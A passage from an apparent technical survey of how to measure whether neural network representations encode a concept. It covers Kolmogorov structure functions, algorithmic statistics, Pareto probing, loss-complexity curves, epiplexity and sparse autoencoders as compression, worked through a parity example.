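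The theory also explains why the decoder that gives the shortest code for a representation can depend on the number of labels. A solution with a loss of L bits per label has a code length of about *n*L + λ log₂ *n* for *n* labels. Suppose a probe can reach either a rough solution with a loss of 0.5 and a λ of 5, or a detailed one with a loss of 0.4 and a λ of 50. The rough solution has the shorter code up to about 5,600 labels and the detailed one does after that, so a code length computed at one dataset size reflects only one of them.

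## The Kolmogorov structure function: fit at every level of complexity

A code length adds a decoder's complexity to its errors, so it does not show how much the fit improves with each extra bit of complexity. In 1974 the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov proposed separating the two with a curve called the structure function, which gives the best fit possible within each limit on a model's complexity. He measured complexity by the length of computer programs, which requires choosing a programming language but not a prior over weights.

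### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string *x* is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs *x* and halts. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because a short loop can print it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than million-bit strings. If the program may also read another string *y*, the fewest bits it needs to produce *x* is called the conditional complexity, K(x | y).

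These lengths depend on the programming language, or reference machine, but the invariance theorem limits by how much. Suppose U and W are two general-purpose languages. Placing an interpreter for W, written in U, in front of any W program gives a U program with the same output. If the interpreter is *c* bits long, then for every string *x*

K_U(x) ≤ K_W(x) + c

An interpreter in the other direction gives the reverse inequality, with its own constant. Because neither constant depends on *x*, *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) concludes that the choice of language makes no essential difference. That is reasonable for a string of a billion bits and an interpreter of 10,000 bits, but much less so for decoders of 5 or 20 bits, like those in the parity example.

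The formulas below leave out these constants, along with terms that grow only with the logarithm of the string's length.

### Sets as models

Kolmogorov's models are finite sets of strings. A set S is a model of *x* if it contains *x*, and its complexity K(S) is the length of the shortest program that lists all its members and halts. One way to send *x* is to send S and then the position of *x* in the list, which takes log₂|S| bits, where |S| is the number of members. No description can be shorter than the shortest one, so

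K(x) ≤ K(S) + log₂|S|

Vereshchagin and Shen (2015), in *Algorithmic statistics revisited*, show why a model also needs a measure of fit. The set of all 100-bit strings is a good model of 100 recorded coin flips but a bad model of 100 zeros. Probability cannot explain the difference, because a fair coin produces either string with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. But the zeros have a much shorter description than most members of the set do. The randomness deficiency measures this:

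δ(x | S) = log₂|S| − K(x | S)

It is close to 0 if *x* is a typical member of S, with no special features that would shorten its description. For the 100 zeros it is close to 100.

The structure function gives the size of the smallest model at each level of complexity:

h(α) = min { log₂|S| : S contains x and K(S) ≤ α }

Here α is the maximum number of bits allowed for describing the set. By the inequality above, the curve never falls below the line K(x) − α, called the sufficiency line. A set on the line is a sufficient statistic, meaning that describing the set and then picking out *x* within it takes no more bits than the shortest description of *x*. The simplest such set is the minimal sufficient statistic.

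As an example, let *x* be 1,000 random bits followed by 1,000 zeros. Its complexity is about 1,000 bits. These are some of its models, with all figures approximate:

| Model | Complexity | log₂ of size | Total | Randomness deficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All strings of 2,000 bits | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Those ending in 1,000 zeros | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Those that also share the first 400 bits of x | 400 | 600 | 1,000 | 0 |
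| x alone | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |

The curve starts at 2,000 and drops to 1,000 as soon as the budget is large enough for a program to specify that the second half is all zeros. From there it follows the sufficiency line, falling by one bit for each bit of budget until it reaches zero. The set of strings ending in 1,000 zeros is the minimal sufficient statistic. It captures the only regularity in *x*, and more complex models just copy random bits. The structure function therefore shows where overfitting starts for a single string, without any assumption about how the string arose.

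### The main theorems

Vereshchagin and Vitányi (2004), in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, proved that the curve also determines how well the best model fits at every budget. Let β(α) be the smallest randomness deficiency of *x* in any set of complexity at most α. Then, up to logarithmic terms,

β(α) = h(α) + α − K(x)

The right-hand side is the height of the curve above the sufficiency line, so a smallest set within the budget is also a best-fitting one. This holds for every string, whereas ordinary statistical guarantees hold only with high probability and often require the true model to be among the candidates.

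The easy half of the theorem is that *x* must be typical of any set that gives a total description close to K(*x*), since otherwise an even shorter description would exist. The converse is surprising, because *x* can be typical of a set that gives a much longer description than necessary. For example, if *x* is typical of the set of 2,000-bit strings that end in 1,000 zeros, it is still typical after we remove an unrelated string *y* from the set. But describing the remaining set requires specifying *y*, which raises the set's complexity to 1,000 bits and the total to 2,000.

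In such a case, a better set always exists. Vereshchagin and Shen explain that if S is hard to compute from *x*, then *x* must belong to many other sets that are about as simple and as small. Otherwise, a search through all such sets would find S. When *x* belongs to many such sets, at least one is simpler than S by about K(S | x) bits. In the example, this simpler set is the one with *y* put back.

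The theorem depends on measuring misfit by the size of the set, as log₂|S|. Compressing the second part of the message as well, and so minimizing K(S) + K(x | S), can fail to distinguish a good model from a bad one. For a string of 1,000 zeros, this total is close to 0 both for the set that contains only that string and for the set of all 1,000-bit strings, which is a terrible model. With log₂|S| in place of K(x | S), the totals are about 0 and 1,000.

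A structure function must fall by at least one bit for each extra bit of budget, because one bit is enough to specify which half of a set contains *x*. Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved that this is nearly the only restriction. For every curve that falls at least this fast, starts no higher than the string's length and has a simple description, some string has approximately that structure function. Two strings of equal length and complexity can therefore have very different curves. One may meet the sufficiency line almost immediately, while the other stays far above it until the budget is large enough to describe the whole string.

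### What a computer can find

No algorithm computes K(x), because a program shorter than the best one found so far may still be running, and there is no general way to tell whether it will halt and print *x*.

The structure function has the same problem, but a computer can approach it from above. It runs all programs of at most α bits in parallel and keeps the smallest set containing *x* that any halted program has listed so far. The log-size of this set eventually reaches h(α), but nobody can tell when that has happened. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that no algorithm computes the curve to any reasonable precision, and that none finds a minimal sufficient statistic even when given both *x* and K(x). The randomness deficiency β(α) is harder still, since no algorithm can approach it steadily from either side.

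So a search can find the best model without being able to measure how good it is. To draw a curve in practice, researchers replace K(S) with a computable measure of complexity, as *Loss-Complexity Landscape and Model Structure Functions* (2025) does.

### From strings to labels

In probing, the data are the concept labels, and the receiver already has the activations. Vereshchagin and Vitányi define a conditional structure function for such cases, in which the program that lists the set S can take other data as input. Applying this definition directly to probing gives an odd result.

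Representation A consists of the 20 raw bits. With 1,000 labeled examples, each possible subset of the 20 positions produces one sequence of 1,000 labels, so there are 2²⁰ candidate sequences. A short program can list them all given the activations, so the set of candidates has almost no complexity, and picking the right sequence from it takes 20 bits. The curve therefore falls to 20 bits at a complexity near zero, so the identity of the hidden subset counts as noise, even though it is the whole content of the decoder.

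The online code does the same thing, since its learner has a very short description and incurs 20 bits of loss while it finds the subset. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove more generally that the smallest total loss of any step-by-step prediction strategy that can be described in at most α bits is approximately h(α).

A structure function for probing must therefore keep the decoder from using the other cases. Achille, Paolini and colleagues (2019), in *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance*, define one for learning tasks in general, in which the model must predict each label from its own input alone. If the inputs are activations, their definition becomes

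h(α) = min { Σ −log₂ f[rᵢ](yᵢ) : K(f) ≤ α }

The structure function at α is the smallest total cross-entropy, or misfit, of any decoder *f* that a program of at most α bits can compute. The decoder must process each input separately because access to the whole dataset could make a complicated task look simple. Suppose that one input happens to contain a program that computes the labels of all the others. A model with access to the whole dataset could run that program, so it would have a very short description however complicated the task was.

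For each budget α, the decoders of at most α bits form a family much like the V of V-information. The height of the curve at α, divided by the number of labels, estimates the conditional V-entropy for that family. The structure function thus covers a series of families, ordered by program length, instead of requiring the choice of one.

The slope of the curve helps to distinguish learning from memorizing. Achille and colleagues show that if each case has its own activation vector and a label drawn at random, the curve is a straight line on which each bit added to the decoder reduces the misfit by one bit. They point out that this is the slowest possible rate, since a decoder can always achieve it by storing labels. A steeper fall means that the decoder captures a regularity shared by several cases.

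Hewitt and Liang's control task lies in between. Each word keeps its random tag, so storing the tag of a common word saves bits every time the word occurs. The curve should fall steeply at first and then slow to the rate of memorization for words that occur once. It should fall faster for real tags, because one rule about word endings or neighboring words covers many words, while a stored random tag covers only one.

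### The curves for the parity example

To draw the curves for the three representations, we count only the bits that select a decoder of a given kind and ignore the fixed cost of the programming language. We also assume that the hidden subset has no pattern that would allow a description shorter than 20 bits. These are the approximate misfits, in bits, for 1,000 labels:

| Budget for the decoder (bits) | A: raw bits | B: noisy copy | C: raw bits plus the label |
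|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 995 | 470 | 0 |
| 17 | 875 | 470 | 0 |
| 18 | 750 | 470 | 0 |
| 19 | 500 | 470 | 0 |
| 20 or more | 0 | 470 | 0 |

For C, 5 bits are enough to name the coordinate that equals the label. For B, it takes about 4 bits to state the error rate, and more complexity doesn't improve the fit. B has only two possible values, so no decoder can tell the cases with errors from the rest.

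A's curve stays high and then drops sharply. A decoder might specify whether each of the first 19 positions belongs to the subset but leave out the last one. When the last bit of the input is 0, the omission doesn't matter, and the decoder predicts the label with certainty. When the bit is 1, the decoder can only give even odds. It therefore saves half of the 1,000 bits. Leaving out a second position reduces the saving to 250 bits, and a third reduces it to 125. If a decoder can use only a few bits, it does better by memorizing.

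If B also contained a unique identifier for each case, a decoder could memorize which labels are wrong. The curve would then fall from 470 to 0, dropping one bit for each bit of complexity added to the decoder. Activations in real networks are closer to this case, because different inputs almost always have different activations. Label noise should therefore appear as a long straight tail, and the decoder at the start of that tail corresponds to the minimal sufficient statistic.

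The two-part code length, which is the lowest value of budget plus misfit along the curve, is about 20 bits for A, 470 for B and 5 for C. A's total is far lower than B's, but A has the lower misfit only at budgets of 20 bits or more. From 4 to 19 bits, B has the lower misfit. C fits at least as well as both from 5 bits upward, so the claim that C encodes the parity better than A or B does not depend on how one weighs complexity against fit. Below 5 bits, the order depends on details of the programming language.

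A code length gives complexity and misfit equal weight. Achille and colleagues also consider other weights, by minimizing misfit plus β times complexity. When β is high, the best decoder is a fixed guess, which leaves 1,000 bits of misfit. For C, naming the right coordinate lowers the sum once β falls below 200, because it removes 1,000 bits of misfit and adds 5 bits of complexity. For A, naming the subset lowers the sum once β falls below 50. A's partial decoders never minimize the sum, because for every β either the fixed guess or the full parity gives a lower one. Minimizing a weighted sum can therefore miss parts of the curve that a strict limit on complexity would reveal.

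Recoding the activations can shift a curve by only a limited amount. If an invertible function *g* turns one network's activations into another's, applying *g* before a decoder for the second network gives a decoder for the first, and this adds at most K(g) bits to the decoder's description. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove the corresponding result for strings. Mutual information would be the same for both networks, but their structure functions can differ because the decoder's description may have to include *g*. For example, turning A into C requires computing the parity, which takes a program of about 20 bits.

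### Programs without time limits

Program length doesn't reflect running time. A program that contains the public key and a routine for factoring it can decrypt all the RSA messages in Xu and colleagues' example. It would be only a few thousand bits long, though it might run for longer than the age of the universe. Measured by the structure function, a large enough collection of encrypted messages would therefore be almost as easy to decode as the original text. Finzi and colleagues likewise observe that unlimited computing time makes many complex objects appear simple. In this respect, the structure function is more like mutual information than like V-information with a family of practical decoders.

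The curve does contain some information about time, but on a very coarse scale. Let BB(α) be the longest running time of any program of at most α bits that eventually halts. Vereshchagin and Shen show that the height of a string's curve above the sufficiency line at budget α is approximately how many bits longer the string's shortest program must be if it has to finish within BB(α) steps. BB(α) grows faster than any computable function, so the time it takes to factor a key soon becomes negligible by comparison.

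### Strings with no simple model

Some strings have no good model much simpler than themselves. Kolmogorov called a string stochastic if some simple set contains it as a typical member. Vereshchagin and Shen (2016), in *Algorithmic statistics*, prove that non-stochastic strings exist. Here is the argument for strings of 1,000 bits and models of at most 300 bits:

1. Consider all sets of complexity at most 300 with at most 2⁶⁰⁰ members. There are fewer than 2³⁰¹ such sets, so together they contain fewer than 2⁹⁰¹ strings. Some 1,000-bit strings are therefore in none of them. Let *u* be the first in alphabetical order.
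2. To find *u*, it is enough to know which program of at most 300 bits runs longest before halting. Once that program has stopped, every other program of that length that will ever halt has also stopped, so the complete list of sets is available. The complexity of *u* is therefore only slightly more than 300 bits.
3. Any set of complexity at most 300 that contains *u* has more than 2⁶⁰⁰ members, although *u* itself takes only about 300 bits to describe. Its randomness deficiency is therefore about 300 bits or more in every such set.

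Nobody can exhibit such a string, a difficulty that Finzi and colleagues trace to Chaitin's incompleteness theorem. Random sampling will produce one only with negligible probability. Vereshchagin and Shen bound the probability that a randomized algorithm outputs an *n*-bit string for which every model of at most α bits has deficiency greater than α. The bound is about 2^(−α), up to a factor that depends on *n* and on the algorithm. Leonid Levin, who studied these curves in the 1970s, told Vereshchagin and Vitányi that he did not believe such strings could exist in the world.

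Vovk (2026), in *The universal measure of probabilistically nonrandom objects*, shows that the rarity of objects with no simple, well-fitting model depends on what counts as simple. The usual results compare strings of one fixed length. If objects can be of any size, some are too large to appear in any set that a program of α bits can list. Vovk weights each object by about 2^(−K), where K is its complexity, and finds that the share without a well-fitting model of α bits shrinks extremely slowly as α grows. But if "simple" means a fixed fraction θ of the object's own complexity, the exceptions are very rare. Among objects of complexity at least *a*, their total weight is at most a constant times 2^(−θa).

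If we can treat a network's training and the labeling of its data as a randomized algorithm with a short description, non-stochastic labels should be rare in probing too. A more likely problem is a curve like A's, which stays high at every budget a researcher tries and then drops sharply at a larger one.

### Models that fit without explaining

Gács, Tromp and Vitányi described universal models, which are sufficient statistics for almost every string, even though we learn next to nothing about the string from them. Suppose *x* has a complexity of 1,000 bits. A computer can run all programs of at most 1,000 bits in parallel and list their outputs as they appear. There are at most about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ outputs. If we cut the list into blocks of 2⁹⁹⁰ strings, we need about 10 bits to specify the block that contains *x* and another 990 to specify the position of *x* in the block. The total is about 1,000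 bits, which is the complexity of *x*, so the block is a sufficient statistic. The exceptions are the strings in the incomplete block at the end of the list, which include the non-stochastic strings.

If *x* is the string of 1,000 random bits followed by 1,000 zeros, both this block and the set of strings ending in 1,000 zeros are simple and sufficient, but only the second describes a property of *x*. The other members of the block have nothing in common with *x* except that their programs halted around the same time. Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved that some block of this kind is nearly as good as any other model at every point on the curve. At any budget where the total description length drops, the best model contains the same information for every string, namely the number of strings of complexity at most α. This undermines their description of the minimal sufficient statistic as the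 meaningful information in the data.

Vereshchagin fixes this by admitting only strong models, those that a short program can compute from *x*, where the program must halt on every input. The set of strings ending in 1,000 zeros qualifies, because a program can check the ending of any string and return a set. The block does not qualify in general, because the obvious program waits for its input to appear in the list and will wait forever if the input's complexity is more than 1,000 bits.

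A program that halts on every input assigns a model to every string, not just to *x*. Milovanov observed that strong models are therefore essentially the cells of simple partitions, and *Orbits as Strong Models* (Banerjee, 2026) builds on this observation. Such a partition divides all strings of a given length into non-overlapping cells, for example by how many ones they contain. A description of *x* then has three parts: the partition, the cell and the position of *x* within the cell.

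Some strings, called "strange", have no strong minimal sufficient statistic. For "normal" strings, strong models fit about as well as arbitrary sets at every level of complexity, and such strings exist for every permitted shape of the curve. Trained probes mostly avoid this problem because an ordinary classifier halts quickly on every activation vector.

Banerjee studies partitions that come from symmetry, in which two strings share a cell if some transformation in a chosen group turns one into the other. If the group contains every rearrangement of the strings, its cells include all sets, so the restriction rules nothing out. The group of invertible linear transformations, which replace the bits of a string with parities of those bits, is more informative. Its cells include the solution sets of systems of parity equations, so it can express the kind of rule that relates A to its label.

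But the linear group misses other simple rules. Banerjee proves by a counting argument that some sets with very short descriptions overlap only slightly with every cell the group can produce. For a typical string in such a set, the set itself is a simple sufficient model, but any sufficient cell takes almost as many bits to specify as the string does. The same argument applies to any family of partitions that a computer can check and whose cells number at most 2 to some fixed power of the string's length. If a search through such a family finds nothing, it therefore shows only that the string lacks that kind of structure, just as a linear probe's failure on A does not rule out a parity.

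## Trade-off curves that can be computed

No algorithm can compute the structure function, so researchers draw similar curves using a complexity measure they can compute. They have to choose that measure, but no longer need to settle on a single probe.

### Pareto probing

In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues score every probe on both accuracy and complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe in the experiment is both simpler and more accurate. The Pareto-optimal probes for a representation form its Pareto frontier, a curve that gives the best accuracy at each level of complexity. The structure function is the same kind of curve, with complexity measured by program length and accuracy replaced by misfit in bits.

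Hypervolume summarizes a frontier in one number, which for two measures is the area under the curve. *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) uses hypervolume with two measures of size at once to compare ways of shrinking a network.

The area is finite only if complexity has a maximum, and the choice of maximum can determine the ranking. In the parity example, let the hypervolume be the area between each curve and the 1,000 bits that the labels take without a decoder. If the maximum is 20 bits, the area for B (the noisy copy) is about eight times the area for A (the raw bits). If it is 100 bits, A's area is about 1.6 times B's. The ranking reverses at a maximum of about 36 bits. Pimentel and colleagues advise against reporting hypervolumes without the curves.

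### Measuring a probe's complexity

Two measures of a linear probe's complexity are the rank and the nuclear norm of its weight matrix *W*. Both are computed from the matrix's singular values, which are the factors by which it stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values, which is also the number of independent directions in the activations that the probe uses. The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values. For example, a matrix with singular values 3, 1 and 0 has a rank of 2 and a nuclear norm of 4.

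To control the nuclear norm, they add a penalty to the probe's training loss:

Σ −log p(yᵢ | rᵢ) + λ‖W‖*

They then train probes with many values of λ. Each λ corresponds to a two-part code with a prior that makes large matrices unlikely, so the frontier shows the results for a range of priors. But the nuclear norm, unlike the rank, depends on the scale of the activations. If we multiply all the activations by 10, a probe with weights a tenth as large makes the same predictions with a tenth of the nuclear norm.

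The other two measures apply to probes of any architecture. For the first, Pimentel and colleagues shuffle the labels across all the words in the training set, train the probe on them, and use its accuracy on that same training set as its complexity. This accuracy shows how many arbitrary labels the probe can store, although labels shuffled this way make a poor control task. For the second, the "fully shuffled" version, they also shuffle the words before the language model processes them, so that the probe can't use the structure of real sentences to memorize the labels.

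These measures also depend on the representation. BERT's vectors vary with the sentence, so a probe can learn different random labels for two occurrences of the same word, which is impossible with fastText because it gives a word the same vector everywhere. The same probe architecture may therefore count as more complex on BERT than on fastText.

### The simplest probes favor the crudest representations

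Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT and fastText with two representations that only identify the word: one-hot vectors and random vectors (one fixed vector for each distinct word). They used five languages (Basque, English, Finnish, Marathi and Turkish) and trained 100 linear probes and 50 neural networks for each combination of language, representation and task.

One-hot vectors gave the best part-of-speech accuracy in every language when the nuclear norm was most tightly limited. A researcher who insisted on the simplest probes would have to conclude that one-hot and random vectors almost always encode more linguistic structure than BERT, a conclusion Pimentel and colleagues call nonsensical. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, fastText or one-hot vectors beat BERT at every level of the nuclear norm. In English, one-hot vectors were best at low complexity and ALBERT at high complexity.

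One-hot vectors do well because a very simple probe can use little besides the word's identity, and guessing each word's most common tag is 86% accurate in English and 72% in Marathi. They also had an advantage because Pimentel and colleagues trained them along with the probe, while all the other representations stayed frozen. Since the penalty covers only *W*, the one-hot vectors could come to encode information about the tags without increasing the penalty. The random vectors were frozen, and their hypervolume for English parts of speech under the nuclear norm was only 0.63, against 0.85 for one-hot vectors and 0.91 for BERT. Any advantage random vectors have over BERT must be limited to the simplest probes.

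Pimentel and colleagues also argue that the usual probing tasks are too easy, since probes that can memorize little do about as well as those that can memorize a lot. They propose full dependency parsing instead, in which the probe must work out, for every word in a sentence, which other word it depends on. Their probe is a standard parser without the component that combines information across the sentence, so most information about context has to come from the representation. These are the hypervolumes for English, with complexity measured by shuffling the labels:

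| Task | BERT | fastText | Random | One-hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Dependency label | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Full parsing | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.32 |

BERT's lead over fastText grows from 5% for part of speech to more than 40% for parsing. BERT also leads clearly on parsing in Basque (0.45 against 0.35) and Finnish (0.51 against 0.38), but only slightly in Turkish (0.39 against 0.35), and it trails slightly in Marathi (0.25 against 0.27). One-hot vectors were still the best representation for parsing under a tight limit on the nuclear norm, so a harder task does not fix the problem with the simplest probes.

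Any rule that judges a representation by its simplest decoder therefore favors representations that supply one crude clue in a convenient form. To avoid this, the rule must set a minimum accuracy for the decoder or use a baseline that contains the same clue. Barez and colleagues still recommend using simple probes where possible and comparing them with probes trained on random representations. This comparison helps only if the random representation preserves the clue. A fixed random vector for each word preserves it, but the fresh noise that Immer and colleagues used for every occurrence does not.

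### Tracing the curve with a penalty

In *Loss-Complexity Landscape and Model Structure Functions*, Alexander Kolpakov defines a structure function for any computable measure of complexity, Comp:

h(α) = min { Loss(S) : Comp(S) ≤ α }

Here S is a model and Loss(S) is its loss on the training data. It is often easier to minimize a weighted sum than to impose a strict limit:

F(λ) = min { Loss(S) + λ · Comp(S) }

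Achille and colleagues minimize the same kind of sum. Each value of λ picks out a model, and so a point on the curve. Kolpakov's duality theorem recovers the whole curve from these minima:

h(α) = max over λ ≥ 0 of [F(λ) − λα]

The theorem assumes the curve is convex, meaning that each extra unit of complexity lowers the loss by no more than the previous unit did. If the curve isn't convex, the formula gives its lower convex envelope, the highest convex curve that never rises above the true curve.

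The difference can be large. For representation A, only the fixed guess and the full parity ever minimize the sum, so F(λ) is 1,000 or 20λ, whichever is smaller. The formula therefore gives a misfit of 500 bits for a 10-bit decoder, when the true figure is about 990. The envelope is a straight line from 1,000 to 0, so the misfit appears to fall steadily even where it barely changes. Researchers can avoid this error by keeping every model they train and plotting the lowest loss under each limit. Kolpakov plots both curves for neural networks.

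Kolpakov also suggests a way to find such jumps. Suppose we pick models at random, with a probability that falls exponentially as Loss + λ · Comp rises. At a value of λ where a simple model and a complex one tie for the lowest sum, we pick both often, so the variance of the complexity peaks. For A, this happens at λ = 50. A tall peak means that the two models differ greatly in complexity, and the envelope may leave out part of the curve between them.

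The results depend on the measure of complexity. Kolpakov fitted decision trees to a noisy sine wave and measured their complexity by depth, by compressed file size, and by the entropy of how the training data was spread over the leaves. For these three measures, in order, the trees that best predicted clean test data had depths of 8, 6 and 11 and total squared errors of 1.21, 0.80 and 1.24. Kolpakov concludes that the bend in such a curve is not a property of the task alone. The measure for neural networks seems especially arbitrary because it combines three properties of the network's graph, then adds the number of training epochs and the inverse of the learning rate.

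For language models, the usual measure of complexity is the number of parameters. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the structure function with scaling laws, the measured curves that relate a language model's loss to its size. The paper treats the structure function as a theoretical lower limit on those curves for any architecture. In one experiment, models of different sizes were trained on facts about individuals, some of whom appeared far more often than others. Small models learned only the most frequent facts, and as model size increased, the models also learned rarer ones.

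### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues measure complexity by program length, as Kolmogorov did, but limit how long the programs may run. They consider all programs that can compute the probability of any possible value of some data X, and draw samples from that distribution, within T steps. Among these they take the program P* with the shortest two-part code:

P* = argmin { |P| + E[−log₂ P(X)] }

The length of this program, |P*|, is the epiplexity of the data, S_T(X). It measures how much structure an observer with that much computing time can find. The expected code length of the data under the program, E[−log₂ P*(X)], is the time-bounded entropy, H_T(X), which measures what still looks random. The output of a pseudorandom number generator has almost maximal time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, even though a short program could predict it without the time limit.

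V-entropy is similar to time-bounded entropy, but V-information has no counterpart to epiplexity, because it does not count the length of the decoder.

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use the neural network that gives the shortest total code within the computing budget. They estimate the length of its program in the two ways mentioned earlier:

- **Prequential coding**, which uses the area under the loss curve, needs only an ordinary training run. It is not rigorous, because it subtracts one upper bound from another and the difference need not be a bound on anything.
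- **Requential coding**, which uses a teacher and a student network, describes a training run that the receiver can repeat. The student learns from data that the teacher generates. The receiver always has the current student, and any sample from the teacher will do, so sending a sample takes only about as many bits as the KL divergence between teacher and student. This method is rigorous but typically 2 to 10 times slower.

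One experiment used cellular automata, rows of black or white cells in which a rule sets each cell's next color from its current color and those of its two neighbors. Given a starting row of 64 cells, language models had to predict the row 48 steps later, in a dataset of 100 million tokens. Rule 15 produces a simple repeating pattern, which the models learned quickly, so epiplexity and entropy were both low. For rule 30, which looks chaotic, the loss never improved, so entropy was at its maximum and epiplexity close to zero. For rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly as the models learned more of the pattern, which gave high epiplexity and moderate entropy.

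Finzi and colleagues also compared web text, chess games and small photographs, with a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. Text had the most epiplexity and photographs the least. More than 99% of the information in the photographs was random, such as exact pixel values.

These experiments measure datasets, and Finzi and colleagues look for data with high epiplexity because a model can learn more from it. To apply the idea to probing, we would use their conditional version, in which the program receives the activations and predicts the labels. The automaton experiment already has this form, with the starting row as the input. In probing, however, we would look for low epiplexity and low entropy, since a label that is easy to read from the activations has both.

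The definition would also need a change, because it treats a whole dataset as one object. For representation A, the program could either contain the hidden subset or work it out from the early labels. Both cost about 20 bits, so the definition would not settle whether the subset is structure or noise. If the program had to predict each label from its own activations alone, as in Achille and colleagues' structure function, the results for 1,000 labels would be clear:

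| Representation | Epiplexity (bits) | Time-bounded entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A: raw bits | 20 | 0 |
| B: noisy copy | 4 | 470 |
| C: raw bits plus the label | 5 | 0 |

These figures, like the earlier curves, leave out the fixed number of bits that the programming language adds. They also depend on the number of labels. With only 10 labels, naming A's subset would take more bits than it saves, so the epiplexity would be about 0 and the entropy 10 bits. If a neural network never finds the subset in training, A will appear to have entropy but no structure.

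### Judging concepts by how well they compress activations

The methods so far measure how many bits it takes to send labels to someone who has the activations. Another approach is to measure how many bits it takes to send the activations themselves, and look for concepts that reduce that number. Researchers often do this with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn a large dictionary of directions, called features, and approximate each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. People can often name the concept a feature responds to, even though the autoencoder is trained without labels.

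Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, argue that researchers should choose between sparse autoencoders by description length instead of sparsity alone. If L₀ features out of a dictionary of D are active, the description takes at most about

L₀ · (B + log₂ D) bits

because each active feature needs log₂ D bits to identify it and B bits for its strength. One published autoencoder for GPT-2 has 25,000 features, of which about 65 are active for each token. With 7 bits per strength, a description takes 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 activations directly at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have a separate entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. Only one feature would then be active at a time, but identifying it would take about 2,000 bits. (Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits, but their own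 formula gives 2,006.)

The comparison somewhat favors the autoencoder, because it reproduces only 93% of the variance in the activations, while the alternatives are exact. The figures also leave out the bits needed to describe the dictionary. At 7 bits per number, GPT-2's dictionary would take about 134 million bits, and the autoencoder would have to encode about 34,000 tokens to save that many. The dictionary of all possible sequences could never save as many bits as it takes to describe.

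Ayonrinde and colleagues also trained autoencoders on MNIST's handwritten digits. Among autoencoders with the same reconstruction error, the one with the shortest description had features that looked like pen strokes. Sparser autoencoders had features that looked like whole digits, and denser ones had features that looked like small fragments.

Description length can also show when a dictionary should have a separate feature for a combination of concepts. Suppose two features are each active on 10% of inputs, independently of each other. Describing which are active takes 0.938 bits per input. Adding a third feature that replaces the two when both occur lowers the average number of active features from 0.20 to 0.19 but lengthens the description to 0.954 bits, so sparsity favors the extra feature and description length does not. If the two features instead occur together on 9% of inputs, the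 extra feature shortens the description to 0.60 bits, and both criteria favor it.

A feature can span several directions. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) groups directions into blocks that switch on together, and applies them to the activations of DINOv3, an image model. The code describing these activations has four parts: which blocks are active, the values within them, the error that remains, and a share of the dictionary. Using blocks reduces the number of bits needed to identify what is active. Identifying 10 blocks out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits, whereas identifying 30 separate directions out of 3,000 takes about 239. But larger blocks require more values. With an allowed error of 20% of the variance, which hardly affected image classification, the shortest descriptions used blocks of two to four directions. Even when blocks could use up to 16 dimensions,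 they used only about three on average.

This approach also separates C from A in the parity example. The parity rule determines the last of C's 21 coordinates from the other 20. Describing the rule takes 20 bits, and using it saves 1,000 bits over 1,000 cases. The 20 random bits of A cannot be compressed, so the parity would never be part of their shortest description.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give conditions under which choosing a dictionary does not make the results as arbitrary as choosing a probe can. Suppose every activation vector is exactly a sum of at most K features from some dictionary, the features are sufficiently distinct, and they occur in a rich enough variety of combinations. They prove that no other well-behaved dictionary can describe all the activations exactly with fewer than K features each, and that any smaller dictionary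 needs at least 2K features for some input. They call K the description length, although K counts features, not bits.

Real activations may not meet these conditions, so Peng and colleagues tested a prediction of the theory on two models that turn text into vectors. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in autoencoders with roughly 4,000 features reappeared in every larger autoencoder. Autoencoders trained on different kinds of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. Many of the features therefore do not depend on the autoencoder's size or training data, but they are still unnamed. To say that a feature represents "noun", a researcher has to compare it with labels and decide how closely the two must match.

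## Whether a definition of encoding can be free of the decoder

Every measure so far depends on something the researcher chooses, such as the family V, the prior, the learner or the measure of complexity. Kolmogorov complexity seems to offer a way out, because it measures all decoders by the same standard, the length of a computer program. The argument goes like this:

1. A general-purpose programming language can express every decoder that a computer can run, so nobody has to choose a family of decoders.
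2. By the invariance theorem, changing the language changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant.
3. The length of the shortest program that reads a concept from a network's activations is therefore an objective measure of how plainly the network encodes that concept.

Gács, Tromp and Vitányi lend this view some support in *Algorithmic Statistics* by calling the Kolmogorov complexity of a string an "absolute and objective" quantification of the information in it. Both premises are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because the additive constant between description languages can be larger than the decoder lengths we want to compare, and a general-purpose language can express decoders that make the activations irrelevant.

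### The constant and the decoder shrink together

Suppose that a decoder *f* gives the true probabilities of the labels. A two-part code for *n* labels then takes, on average,

L(n) = K(f) + n · H(Y | R)

bits. K(f), the length of the decoder, is the part that should measure how hard the concept is to read. Dividing by *n* gives the cost per label, which is K(f)/n + H(Y | R). As *n* grows, the first term vanishes and the cost approaches H(Y | R), which equals H(Y) − I(Y; R). With enough labels, the cost per label therefore measures only mutual information.

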